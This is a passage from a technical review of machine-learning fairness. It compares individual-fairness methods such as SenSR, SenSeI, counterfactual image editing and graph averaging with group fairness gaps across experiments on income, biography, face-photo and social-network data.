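The proposed solution replaces the lottery's fixed chance with a curve that rises continuously between the two thresholds. If the curve is made of straight-line segments, a white borrower's chance changes by at most 4.4 percentage points per point of score, and a black borrower's by at most 22. Accuracy hardly changes, and the groups' error rates stay almost equal. But Hispanic borrowers keep a single threshold at a score of 30, so their chance still jumps from 0 to 100%, and they never get the intermediate chances other groups get. The solution therefore fails both individual criteria for Hispanic borrowers.

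Equal opportunity alone usually doesn't require this lottery, but a hard threshold for each group still gives different decisions to some people with nearly equal scores. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) considers drawing each group's threshold at random from a distribution. If the distribution is spread out, a person's chance of a positive decision rises smoothly with their score, though people with equal scores in different groups can still have different chances.

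### Does a better metric remove the conflict?

Small and colleagues do not count people from different groups as similar, so their definition of individual fairness allows a black and a white borrower with the same score to have different chances. Xu and Strohmer's definition does not allow this. Whether the two criteria conflict therefore depends partly on who counts as similar, which is the basis of Binns's reply.

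Binns argues that the real disagreement is about why groups differ. Suppose a college concludes that hardship lowers one group's scores on the SAT admissions test by 100 points. It can then treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other, and accept both applicants. If the college rejects an applicant from the other group who scored 1550, that applicant can object only by disputing the 100-point correction.

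If the college instead attributes the difference to personal choices, it can compare raw scores and require calibration, which allows groups to have different acceptance rates. In both cases, it can find an individual and a group criterion that agree. Criteria conflict when they rest on different assumptions, as raw scores and demographic parity do. Binns adds that the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't help in choosing between them, because it doesn't specify which similarities matter.

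A corrected metric still treats groups differently. Adding 100 points to one group's scores and accepting everyone who reaches 1600 is the same as using a threshold of 1500 for that group and 1600 for the other. The college needs to know each applicant's group, and the legal obstacles to separate thresholds apply here too. The correction therefore removes the main practical attraction of individual fairness, that it can work without group labels.

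Changing the metric could also make the claim about similar representations true by definition. Dwork and colleagues suggest finding the metric closest to the original one under which the two groups are only a small Wasserstein distance apart. If a developer does this for the qualified members, W1 is small by construction, and any sufficiently smooth model must have a small gap. In the example with 900 applicants, moving group B up by 0.40 puts all the qualified people at 0.90, and averaging then gives them all a score of 1. But the developer would find the 0.40 by comparing the qualified members of the two groups, and could already measure any gap from the same data.

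The claim can be tested if the correction is estimated independently. A college could estimate the 100 points from a study of how much paid coaching raises scores, and a bank could check how its clerks handled late payments. The correction might then be wrong or incomplete. If the disadvantaged group's qualified applicants score 150 points lower on average, a 100-point correction leaves them 50 points behind. If they score only 60 points lower, it puts them 40 points ahead. Adding the same number to every score in the group also does not change any difference in spread between the groups.

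The effect also depends on the group criterion. Binns mainly pairs the corrected metric with demographic parity, but notes that similar assumptions could justify equal error rates. A correction that makes whole groups alike can widen the gap among people recorded as qualified, just as aligning whole groups did. Binns might answer that the record of who is qualified is also suspect, since discrimination at college can lower graduation rates.

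Independent evidence for a correction may be hard to find. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) calls turning observed data into a metric "ill-posed" without further context. Part of the difficulty is that score, group and outcome alone are not enough to tell whether a correction is due, as in the two lending worlds with identical numbers.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that there is no principled way to choose a metric. If a second algorithm learns the metric, someone has to check whether that algorithm is fair, and using the smoothness rule for this check would require another metric. Equally accurate algorithms can also produce very different metrics. Human judges may be biased, and they have to decide which differences between people are morally relevant before anyone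 can apply the rule. A useful approximate metric may still be possible under this objection, but most of the moral reasoning happens before smoothing begins.

Eva proposes a group criterion instead, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The averaged scores in the example with 900 applicants violate this criterion, because group B's base rate is 37.5 points higher than group A's but its mean score is 47 points lower. Base rate tracking cannot replace equal opportunity, however. A score calibrated within each group always satisfies it, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. The bank that knew every applicant's exact chance of repaying had calibrated scores and still had a gap of 21 points.

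## In which experiments did the gap fall?

Smoothing can narrow or widen the gap, depending on the metric and on how qualified people are distributed, so only experiments can show which happens on real data. The best-known favorable results date from 2019 and 2020 and come from SenSR, SenSeI and pairwise fair representations, three of the methods described earlier.

### Predicting income

Yurochkin and colleagues tested SenSR on the Adult data, where a model predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The data cover 45,222 people, two-thirds of them men. They split the data at random ten times, training on 80% and testing on the rest each time, and averaged the results. Yurochkin and Sun later ran SenSeI on the same task with a heavy weight on fairness and compared its results with the earlier figures. Gaps are in percentage points.

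| Method | Balanced accuracy | RMS gap, sex | Larger gap, sex | RMS gap, race | Consistency, race and sex | Consistency, husband or wife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 17.9 | 21.6 | 8.9 | 86.5% | 84.8% |
| Projection | 82.7% | 14.5 | 19.2 | 6.4 | 100% | 86.8% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 8.2 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 84.1% | 80.7% |
| CoCL | 79.0% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 8.0 | not reported | not reported |
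| SenSR | 78.9% | 6.8 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 96.3% | 94.5% |

The first consistency column gives the share of people whose predicted income class stays the same under all four combinations of race (white or not) and sex. The second gives the share whose class stays the same when "husband" becomes "wife" or the reverse.

As in the earlier results on tweets and biographies, "RMS" (root mean square) means the square root of the average squared difference. Here it combines the difference among high earners, which is the equal opportunity gap, with the difference among low earners, which equal opportunity does not cover. The RMS gap can therefore fall while the equal opportunity gap rises, for example if the difference grows from 10 to 15 points among high earners but shrinks from 20 to 5 among low earners.

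The "larger gap" column limits how misleading this can be, because the equal opportunity gap cannot exceed it. The smaller of the two differences follows from the other figures:

smaller gap = √(2 × RMS² − larger²).

With ordinary training, the smaller gap between men and women is √(2 × 17.9² − 21.6²), or about 13.2 points, which is approximate because the inputs are averages over ten splits. The equal opportunity gap was at least about 13 points with ordinary training, at most 8.7 with SenSR and at most 5.3 with SenSeI, so it fell whether it was the larger or the smaller of the two gaps. The evidence on race is weaker. The larger gap was 10.5 points with ordinary training and 6.7 with SenSR, but the smaller gap with ordinary training was about 6.9 by the same calculation, so the equal opportunity gap might have fallen only from 6.9 points to 6.7.

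The standard errors are half a point or less, but they only measure how much the results vary between random splits of the same people. Each test set contains about 330 women who earn at least $50,000, and the whole dataset contains about 1,600. If a model correctly identifies 80% of these women, a sample of 1,600 gives a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. The gap between men and women fell by more than that.

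### Predicting occupations

The biographies experiment has a cleaner result, because accuracy did not fall. Yurochkin and Sun used the language model BERT to turn 400,000 short biographies from 28 occupations into vectors, then trained a network to predict each person's occupation. A person counts as "qualified" for nursing if they are a nurse, and the gap for nursing is the difference between the shares of male and female nurses whom the network correctly classifies. The RMS gap combines the gaps for all 28 occupations.

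| Method | Balanced accuracy | RMS gap | Average gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 94.2% |
| SenSeI | 84.3% | 8.6 | 5.4 | 97.7% |
| SenSR | 84.2% | 8.7 | 5.4 | 97.6% |
| Random swaps (CLP) | 84.1% | 8.7 | 5.6 | 97.4% |

These figures are averages over ten random splits, each using 70% of the biographies for training. The RMS gap is larger than the plain average because some occupations have much larger gaps than others. Together, the RMS and the average imply that the gaps had a standard deviation across occupations of about 9 points before SenSeI and 7 after.

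Yurochkin and Sun suggest that accuracy held up because ignoring gender stops the model from relying on chance associations between gender and occupation. The comparison is slightly flawed because they trained the ordinary model at a tenth of the learning rate used for the others.

Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) is the word-swapping method from the toxic comment test, applied here to gendered words. It narrowed the gap almost as much as SenSeI did, without a similarity metric or a search for the worst case. This experiment therefore shows little added benefit from SenSeI's metric. All three methods need only the pronouns in the text and no separate record of anyone's sex, so the results are evidence that a developer without group labels can narrow the gap.

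Much of the gap remained, however. After SenSeI, the RMS gap was still 8.6 points, even though only 2.3% of biographies changed predicted occupation when the researchers swapped pronouns and names. Most of the remaining gap must come from other differences between the biographies of men and women in the same occupation.

The same paper's test on toxic comments grouped comments by the identities they mention, such as "white" or "Muslim". Yurochkin and Sun measured how much accuracy varied across nine groups, not the gap in true positive rates. SenSeI lowered the standard deviation of accuracy from 8.1 points to 5.2, while balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.1%. Random swaps again did nearly as well, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

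### Pulling linked people together

Pairwise fair representations are a more direct test of the claim than SenSR and SenSeI, because they constrain the representation itself. Lahoti and colleagues trained a classifier on these representations and compared its false positive and false negative rates between groups. On all three datasets, both rates were nearly equal between groups, about as balanced as after the threshold adjustment that Hardt and colleagues proposed.

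In the simulated admissions data, coaching inflates one group's test scores and other supplementary marks without improving their ability to finish graduate school. The links between applicants already corrected for this. The method narrowed the gap and also ranked applicants more accurately than a model trained on the original data, which makes sense because the links contained correct information that the scores lacked. A correct metric can therefore improve accuracy while narrowing the gap.

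The two real datasets are harder to interpret. One covers 1,993 American communities, and the task is to predict which are violent. The two groups are majority-white communities and all others. Lahoti and colleagues linked communities whose residents had given them equivalent safety ratings on a review website. They warn that residents tend to see their own neighborhoods favorably, which may bias the links toward African American neighborhoods. In the other dataset, COMPAS, they linked defendants who had the same risk rank within their own racial group, even if their actual risk differed.

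On the communities data, similarity in the residents' ratings conflicted with similarity in the recorded data. As the model became more consistent between communities linked by similar ratings, it became less consistent between communities with similar records. Error rates still moved closer together, so the gap narrowed because of the choice of links, not because the model was smoother overall.

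The model in the same experiment may also have discarded a good deal of information. Of the majority-white communities, 35% count as violent, compared with 86% of the others, yet the model labeled nearly equal shares of both groups violent, with nearly equal error rates. Under the bound that Matsui Smola and Smola proved, if acceptance rates and error rates each differed by as much as 10 points between the groups, the true positive rate could exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.20/0.51, or 39 points. This limit shrinks as both differences shrink, so the decisions can depend less on which communities are violent.

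On both real datasets, giving the links more weight made the ranking slightly less accurate for the majority group but more accurate for the protected group.

A classifier can balance error rates while barely distinguishing qualified applicants from unqualified ones. In the same study, LFR, an earlier rival method for learning fair representations, also balanced them on one version of the simulated data, but by accepting virtually every applicant. It ranked a qualified applicant above an unqualified one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking.

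### Later tests

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), which shares two authors with the SenSR paper, ran SenSR on Adult again with a different learned metric. The new version did better than the original in almost every respect. Group fairness and accuracy were better with gender as an input, while consistency under changes of race and gender was better without it.

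*Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) compared SenSR with ordinary training, projection and Reductions, which directly limits differences in error rates. It measured the average odds difference, which averages the groups' differences in true and false positive rates. SenSR improved this considerably for gender but only marginally for race, much as it had on Adult. A statistical test found individual unfairness in the ordinary model in every run, but never in SenSR. Reductions greatly improved group fairness while remaining individually unfair, which is the opposite of what the claim would suggest.

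In the most recent rerun, Zhao and Ng (2026) trained SenSR and SenSeI on Adult but did not report the gap for these models or for their own method, so their results don't show whether it fell. They warn that a model can have strong local consistency and still produce systematic disparities between groups.

### What made the gap fall?

Consistency under changes of race and sex can't on its own explain why the gap fell. Projection deletes the directions in the Adult data that SenSR's metric ignores, including race and sex, and then trains normally. Changing someone's recorded race or sex cannot affect the resulting model, so it is perfectly consistent. Its RMS gap between men and women was still 14.5 points. The consistency test compares each person with a copy whose race or sex has been changed, but real high-earning women also differ from high-earning men in other ways, such as occupation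 and hours worked.

Adversarial debiasing, in which an adversary predicts a person's group from the classifier's output, cut the gap from 17.9 points to 8.2, but both kinds of consistency got worse. The model can use a person's sex to offset other differences between men and women, in which case changing the recorded sex changes the decision.

The metric is a more plausible cause of the smaller gap. It leaves out the directions that projection deletes, so qualified men and women are closer together by design, and the transport bound on the gap is smaller even before smoothing. Building the metric required group labels, so the result on Adult doesn't show what a developer without those labels could achieve.

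The experiments enforced smoothness in the remaining directions only over very small distances, if at all. SenSR's training could change a person's other features only within an average squared distance of 0.001, or about 0.03 of a standard deviation for a feature such as age. SenSeI's limit on Adult was 0.01, or a tenth of a standard deviation. In the toxic comment experiment the limit was zero, so both methods trained only for invariance along the identity words' directions.

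This is puzzling, because ignoring those directions should not do more than projection does. If SenSR could change people's records by any amount, but only along the ignored directions, it would penalize a model for its worst prediction anywhere along them. A model would gain nothing by varying its predictions along these directions, because a single prediction in between would be at least as good for both high and low earners. The best model would therefore ignore the directions, which is what projection achieves.

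The further fall from 14.5 points to 6.8 must therefore come from the small changes SenSR allows in other features, or from the way the networks trained. Consistency between husbands and wives was 86.8% with projection and 93.4% with SenSR, although the similarity metric did not single out those two categories. This may help explain the fall, because a model that relies less on whether someone is a husband will probably score high-earning men and women more alike. Repeating the experiment without allowing changes in other features would show whether those changes were responsible.

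Lost accuracy is another possible cause, since a model whose predictions don't depend on its data has no gap. Replacing a random share of a model's decisions with coin tosses shrinks its gaps in the same proportion as the amount by which its balanced accuracy exceeds 50%. Lowering the ordinary model's balanced accuracy from 82.9% to SenSR's 78.9% in this way would reduce the RMS gap only from 17.9 points to 15.7. CoCL, a penalty method tested on a different kind of model, had almost the same balanced accuracy as SenSR and a gap of 16.3 points. So a random loss of accuracy explains little of SenSR's result.

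If coin tosses lowered adversarial debiasing's balanced accuracy from 81.5% to 78.9%, its gap would fall from 8.2 points to about 7.5. SenSR's gap of 6.8 points is within the margin of error of that. SenSeI has a clearer lead, with a gap of 4.3 points compared with about 7.0 for adversarial debiasing at equal accuracy. Neither comparison includes separate thresholds for each group, which might have closed the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy.

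Separating these causes would take four models: one with ordinary training, one that is smooth in Euclidean distance, one that only ignores the group directions, and one that does both. The experiment on the sentiment of names came close to this design. Projection alone left a difference in log-odds of 1.00 by race and 1.99 by sex. Euclidean smoothness left a larger difference by race and a smaller one by sex, and SenSR left the smallest of the three on both. But names have no true outcome, so the experiment could not measure a gap among qualified people.

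A test on people would also have to compare the four models at equal balanced accuracy and report the gap separately for high and low earners. It could add a model that does not use a direction that predicts income equally well but is unrelated to sex. If the gap fell as much in that model, the cause would be lost information rather than the removal of group differences.

Adult is a good dataset for trying this because smoothing barely reduces accuracy there. When Zhao and Ng applied their strongest penalty, the chance of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner fell only from 87.7% to 87.4%. On COMPAS, the same penalty brought neighbors' predictions 68% closer together, a much larger change than on Adult, but the equivalent chance fell from 67.4% to 61.8%, so a smaller gap there could reflect a worse model. Zhao and Ng kept a record of each person's group for evaluation, so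 they could calculate the gap at each penalty strength from predictions their models already make.

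## In which experiments did the gap persist or grow?

On income records and short biographies, SenSR and SenSeI narrowed the gap between men and women. Jung, Yu and colleagues found in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2024) that neither SenSeI nor a more direct way of making a model ignore sex narrowed the gap on photographs of faces. In tests on social networks, averaging people's representations with those of their contacts has often coincided with a wider gap.

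### Photographs edited to change a person's sex

Jung and colleagues studied counterfactual fairness, which requires a model to make the same prediction about a person as it would if that person's sex or race were different. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe this as a special case of the smoothness rule, in which a person counts as similar only to their counterfactual version.

Testing it on photographs requires two pictures of the same face, one as a man and one as a woman. Jung and colleagues made the second picture with InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing model that follows written instructions such as "turn the woman into a man". They edited 720 test photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and 632 from another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

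Five annotators then judged every pair on nine sex characteristics, such as facial hair, jawline and hairline. They also judged makeup, because the editing model tended to remove it when it altered feminine features. The researchers kept only pairs that at least three annotators called correct, which left 230 for CelebA and 144 for LFW. Five new annotators checked these pairs and found that sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of the CelebA pictures and 98.6% of the LFW ones, while smiles and blond or gray hair had stayed the same in 96.0% and 93.8%. The editing worked less well on men in CelebA, where the filter removed 80% of their pictures and 57% of women's. About two thirds of the remaining CelebA pairs therefore start from a photograph of a woman.

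### Fewer changed predictions, but no smaller gap

The classifiers had to recognize blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. Jung and colleagues counted how often a prediction changed between the original and the edited picture. On the full original test sets, they also measured the disparity in equalized odds, which is the larger of two gaps between men and women, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. If blond people count as "qualified", the equal opportunity gap is the gap in true positive rates, so it cannot exceed this disparity.

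The experiments compared ordinary training with four alternatives. The first adds edited pictures to the training data. The second, called matched pairs, penalizes the squared distance between the model's outputs for two pictures of the same face. SenSeI penalizes differences in output between comparable inputs, and LASSI trains an encoder to place edited versions of an image close together. Disparities are in percentage points.

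| Training | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: changed predictions | CelebA: disparity | LFW: accuracy | LFW: changed predictions | LFW: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 | 90.9% | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| Edited pictures added | 95.4% | 4.7% | 44.7 | 90.3% | 12.2% | 7.9 |
| Matched pairs | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 | 89.8% | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| SenSeI | 95.3% | 8.0% | 52.3 | 87.8% | 16.1% | 9.2 |
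| LASSI | 91.1% | 9.7% | 31.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

In CelebA, the ordinary model's 47-point disparity is almost certainly the gap in true positive rates. If the difference were instead among people without blond hair, the model would mislabel at least 47% of either the men or the women in that class. Because the model mislabels only 4.5% of all photographs, that group could make up no more than a tenth of the collection, and both groups are much larger. The same reasoning applies to matched pairs and SenSeI.

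The increases may be due to chance. Over four training runs, the disparity had a standard deviation of 5.6 points for the ordinary model and 5.3 for SenSeI, so rises of four or five points are not much larger than the noise. The rises on LFW are only one or two points and are also uncertain. Still, although matched pairs cut changed predictions on CelebA by three quarters, nothing suggests that the gap narrowed.

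LASSI did lower the disparity by more than chance would explain. But it hardly reduced the changed predictions, so the improvement can't come from ignoring sex. Its accuracy was also well below 93.6%, the minimum the researchers set when choosing each method's settings. A classifier that misses more blond people of both sexes can have a smaller gap for that reason alone. LFW has too few photographs to train the generative model that LASSI needs.

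### What the two pictures still share

Jung and colleagues blame features that are correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. The edit changes a woman's jawline and skin but leaves her long hair. Both pictures then show long hair, so training on the pair cannot teach the model to ignore hair length. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so a model that can no longer use the jawline to predict blond hair can use hair length instead.

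To test this, they took 160 photographs, 40 for each combination of sex and hair color, and painted rough strokes where hair should appear or disappear. A second editing model turned the strokes into realistic long or short hair. The new hair length changed 15.3% of predictions by the ordinary model and 20.4% by the model trained on matched pairs. The difference is about eight photographs, so it supports the explanation without proving it.

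The edited faces provide another check. When the editor turns a woman into a man, the hair usually stays long, so the two clues to sex conflict. They should partly cancel out in a model that uses both, but not in one that uses only hair length. On the edited CelebA pictures, the disparity was 15.9 points for the ordinary model and 62.8 points for the model trained on matched pairs.

Hair length probably isn't the only such feature. Jung and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of the model trained on matched pairs. The classifiers detected hats with 73% accuracy, bangs with 68% and hair length with 65%. All three are strongly correlated with sex in CelebA. Pale skin is too, but the classifiers could barely detect it, so the model probably doesn't rely on it.

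In a synthetic test, the researchers sorted small pictures of animals and vehicles into two classes and added speckled noise, which stood in for sex, to 20% of one class and 80% of the other. A change in contrast stood in for hair length, and the researchers controlled how strongly it was correlated with the noise. When the correlation was strong, training on matched pairs cut the share of predictions that changed from 17.9% to 2.1%, but the disparity was 33.2 points, compared with 27.5 for ordinary training. Above a correlation setting of 0.7, where 0.5 means no correlation, the model trained on matched pairs was also more sensitive to contrast than the ordinary one.

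Their theorem limits the disparity for a classifier that completely ignores sex characteristics. Among people with the same true outcome, men's and women's rates can differ by at most the largest change in the prediction that altering the correlated feature (here, hair length) could cause, averaged over the features that reveal the outcome (hair color). The proof pairs men with women, as the transport bound does. It assumes that the features showing hair color have the same distribution in blond men as in blond women, so only hair length can cause a difference.

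Suppose 80% of blond women and 20% of blond men have long hair, and the model recognizes 90% of blond people with long hair and 40% of those with short hair. The model treats every edited pair identically but recognizes 80% of blond women and 50% of blond men, a gap of 30 points. The theorem's limit is 50 points, which the gap would reach if all the blond women had long hair and all the blond men had short hair. There would be no gap if long hair were equally common among blond women and blond men, or if the model ignored hair length.

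### Learning from the ordinary model

Since the ordinary model seemed to depend less on hair length, Jung and colleagues used it to train a better one. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CKD), is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the vectors that a teacher model computes. For each pair of pictures, the student's target is

½ · (teacher's vector for the original + teacher's vector for the edited picture).

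The student learns to give both pictures this vector. Averaging removes much of the information about sex characteristics, and copying the teacher keeps the student from relying more on hair length. The full method also uses the penalty from matched pairs. On CelebA the vectors come from the layer just before the final decision, so this experiment tests similar representations directly.

| Training | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: changed predictions | CelebA: disparity | LFW: disparity |
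|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 | 7.7 |
| Matched pairs | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 | 8.7 |
| CKD | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| Reweighting | 95.2% | 5.5% | 24.2 | 6.9 |
| MFD | 94.4% | 4.6% | 19.0 | 2.2 |
| MFD with edited pictures | 93.8% | 3.9% | 14.4 | 2.5 |

Under CKD, the disparity on CelebA was 13.2 points. The gap cannot exceed the disparity, so it fell by at least 34 points. Changing hair length altered 10.9% of predictions, fewer than for either earlier model. The disparity depended heavily on the choice of teacher. With a teacher trained on matched pairs, it was 34.5 points on CelebA and 9.3 on LFW. The LFW disparity was worse than with ordinary training.

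Methods designed to reduce group differences directly did nearly as well as CKD. MFD penalizes differences between the feature distributions of men and women, and with edited pictures added to its training data, it came within about a point of CKD on both collections. Reweighting the training examples halved the disparity on CelebA and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. CKD also needs group labels, because the editing instruction depends on whether the original picture shows a man or a woman.

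### When ignoring group does equalize error rates

Anthis and Veitch proved in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) that, in some settings, a model that ignores group must satisfy equalized odds. They assume that nothing causes both a person's group and either their features or their outcome, and that group and outcome don't affect each other. They also assume that once group is known, only features that group does not affect carry information about the outcome, and that no causal effects cancel out by coincidence.

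Under these assumptions, a counterfactually fair model uses only features that group doesn't affect. Whether its error rates are equal depends on why group and outcome are correlated in the data. Suppose a hospital's records cover only patients who had lab work. Sick people and wealthy people are more likely to have it done, so wealth and illness are correlated in the records even if neither causes the other. Among the sick patients on record, test results that wealth doesn't affect have the same distribution for rich and poor. A model that uses only those results therefore detects the same share of sick patients in both groups.

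The criterion this kind of model satisfies depends on the source of the correlation. If group affects how outcomes are recorded, for example because police detect a larger share of one group's crimes, the model satisfies demographic parity. If group and the features used for prediction both affect who is included in the data, it satisfies calibration.

Anthis and Veitch checked this on the Adult data with an artificial group, which they assigned at random and then allowed to influence people's recorded race. The difference in error rates was 0.2 points when outcome and group determined who entered the data, 7.9 points when features and group did, and 9.1 points when group distorted the recorded outcome. Because the group was artificial, the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that data on real sex or race meet the conditions.

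Photographs can easily violate the first assumption. In a table, sex is usually fixed at birth, and it may influence hair length but can't result from it. But "sex" in a photograph means a set of visible traits, which can share a cause with hair length, such as a person's taste in grooming. An edit that changes those traits but not the hair then leaves a difference between the groups.

The result also depends on who counts as the same person with a different sex. If the edits had also changed hair length, the model would have learned from the matched pairs to ignore it. Anthis and Veitch give a harder case, in which a black defendant's white counterpart might have grown up in the same neighborhood or a different one. They don't try to settle which comparison is right.

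### Averaging people with their contacts

Graph neural networks make predictions about people in a network, and they give linked people similar representations by design. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, start from a standard version that repeats one step:

new vector = (1 − γ) · weighted average of current vectors nearby + γ · original vector.

The average covers the person and everyone linked to them, and a smaller γ means more smoothing. Repeating the step minimizes a sum that includes a graph Laplacian penalty, the kind that Lahoti and colleagues used to pull linked people together. But Lahoti and colleagues linked people they judged equally deserving, while a social network links people who know each other and may mostly belong to the same group.

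Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, measured the equal opportunity gap with and without averaging. Two of their three datasets come from Pokec, a Slovak social network. In these, the model predicts a user's field of work, and the groups are users from two regions. The third dataset covers NBA basketball players linked on Twitter. The model predicts whether a player earns more than the median salary, and the groups are American and overseas players.

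| Data | Links within a group | Gap without network | Gap with network position as a feature | Gap with averaging | Accuracy without network | Accuracy with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 95% | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Pokec-n | 96% | 7.1 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 63.1% | 70.5% |
| NBA | 73% | 6.1 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 63.6% | 71.2% |

In the middle column of gaps, the model receives a description of each person's position in the network but does no averaging. The gap grew somewhat with this information and more with averaging. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each contact, had gaps of 8.4, 12.0 and 15.9 points, also larger than those of the model without the network.

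Part of the increase may come from better prediction. If coin tosses replaced enough of the averaging model's predictions to bring its accuracy down to that of the model without the network, its gap would shrink to 6.9 points on Pokec-z, 8.2 on Pokec-n and 11.4 on the NBA data. Greater accuracy could therefore explain most of the increase on Pokec-n, where the gap was originally 7.1 points, but less than half of it on Pokec-z. The NBA figures are unreliable because the test set has only about 200 players, and fewer than 30 of them are high earners in the smaller group.

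### Why links within a group matter

Averaging can bring two groups closer while making them easier to tell apart. Suppose qualified people's scores average 0.25 in group A and −0.25 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. At a threshold of 0, about 60% of qualified people in group A and 40% in group B pass, a gap of 20 percentage points.

Suppose we replace each person's score with the average for ten qualified contacts, 95% of whom come from the person's own group. The few contacts from the other group reduce the difference between the groups' averages from 0.50 to 0.45. But averaging ten scores also cuts the standard deviation to about 0.32, so each group's scores cluster around its own average. About 76% of group A and 24% of group B now pass, a gap of 52 points. The Wasserstein distance between the groups falls slightly, while their total variation distance rises from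 0.20 to 0.52.

The gap would be about 30 points if three quarters of each person's links were inside their own group, would stay near 20 if two thirds were, and would disappear if half were. Averaging therefore helps if enough links cross between groups, as they did with Lahoti and colleagues' judgments of equal merit.

Experiments support this mechanism, though mostly for demographic parity. In the synthetic networks of *FMP* (2022), averaging generally increased the difference in acceptance rates more when more links fell within groups. The increase was also larger in denser networks, as expected if averaging over more contacts narrows each group's spread. *BeMap* (2023) compares two neural networks on Pokec-z that differ only in whether they average, using a simple classifier to predict people's group from the first layer of each. The classifier put everyone in the majority group when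 the network didn't average, but could identify members of the minority when it did.

A network's links can also carry more information about people's group than about their outcome. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes a network of German credit applicants in which 81% of links join people of the same sex, but only 59% join people with the same credit outcome. Averaging over such links tends to preserve differences between the sexes better than differences between good and bad borrowers.

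### Recent tests on networks

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, attribute the effect to differences in how fast patterns fade. Repeated averaging quickly removes patterns that vary sharply between linked people, while patterns that change slowly across the network last longest. When most links are within groups, the difference between groups is one of these slow patterns, so it is among the last to fade.

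In the paper's own tests, averaging didn't always do harm. Across all the datasets, acceptance rates differed between groups by an average of 8.6 points with a standard averaging network and 8.5 without one. On COMPAS, a graph attention network had a disparity of 1.25 points, compared with 5.46 for an ordinary neural network, on a measure that the paper calls both equal odds and equal opportunity. But the graph attention network had the larger difference in acceptance rates, so demographic parity results can be misleading about the gap in true positive rates.

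Adding a few links between groups may not be enough. In *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (2025), a standard averaging network had a gap of 8.5 points on data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The gap was 8.3 points with either random links or links predicted by a model added, a difference within the variation between runs.

Individual fairness penalties that rely on a similarity graph carry a similar risk. On COMPAS, Zhao and Ng's penalty reduced the average difference between a person's yes-or-no prediction and those of their nearest neighbors from about 12 points to 1. If most of those neighbors are in the person's own group, neighbors' predictions can become this similar while the groups' predictions move apart. Before linking people, Zhao and Ng remove the directions in which group averages differ, which should produce more links between groups.

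After each averaging step, Kariotakis and Konar shift each person's vector by the difference between the overall average and the average for that person's group, so all groups have the same average representation. On Pokec-z, this cut the difference in acceptance rates from 5.2 points to 0.7, while accuracy fell only from 67.6% to 67.2%. They tested only demographic parity. A version for equal opportunity would have to equalize the averages of qualified people only, and we don't know which new applicants are qualified.
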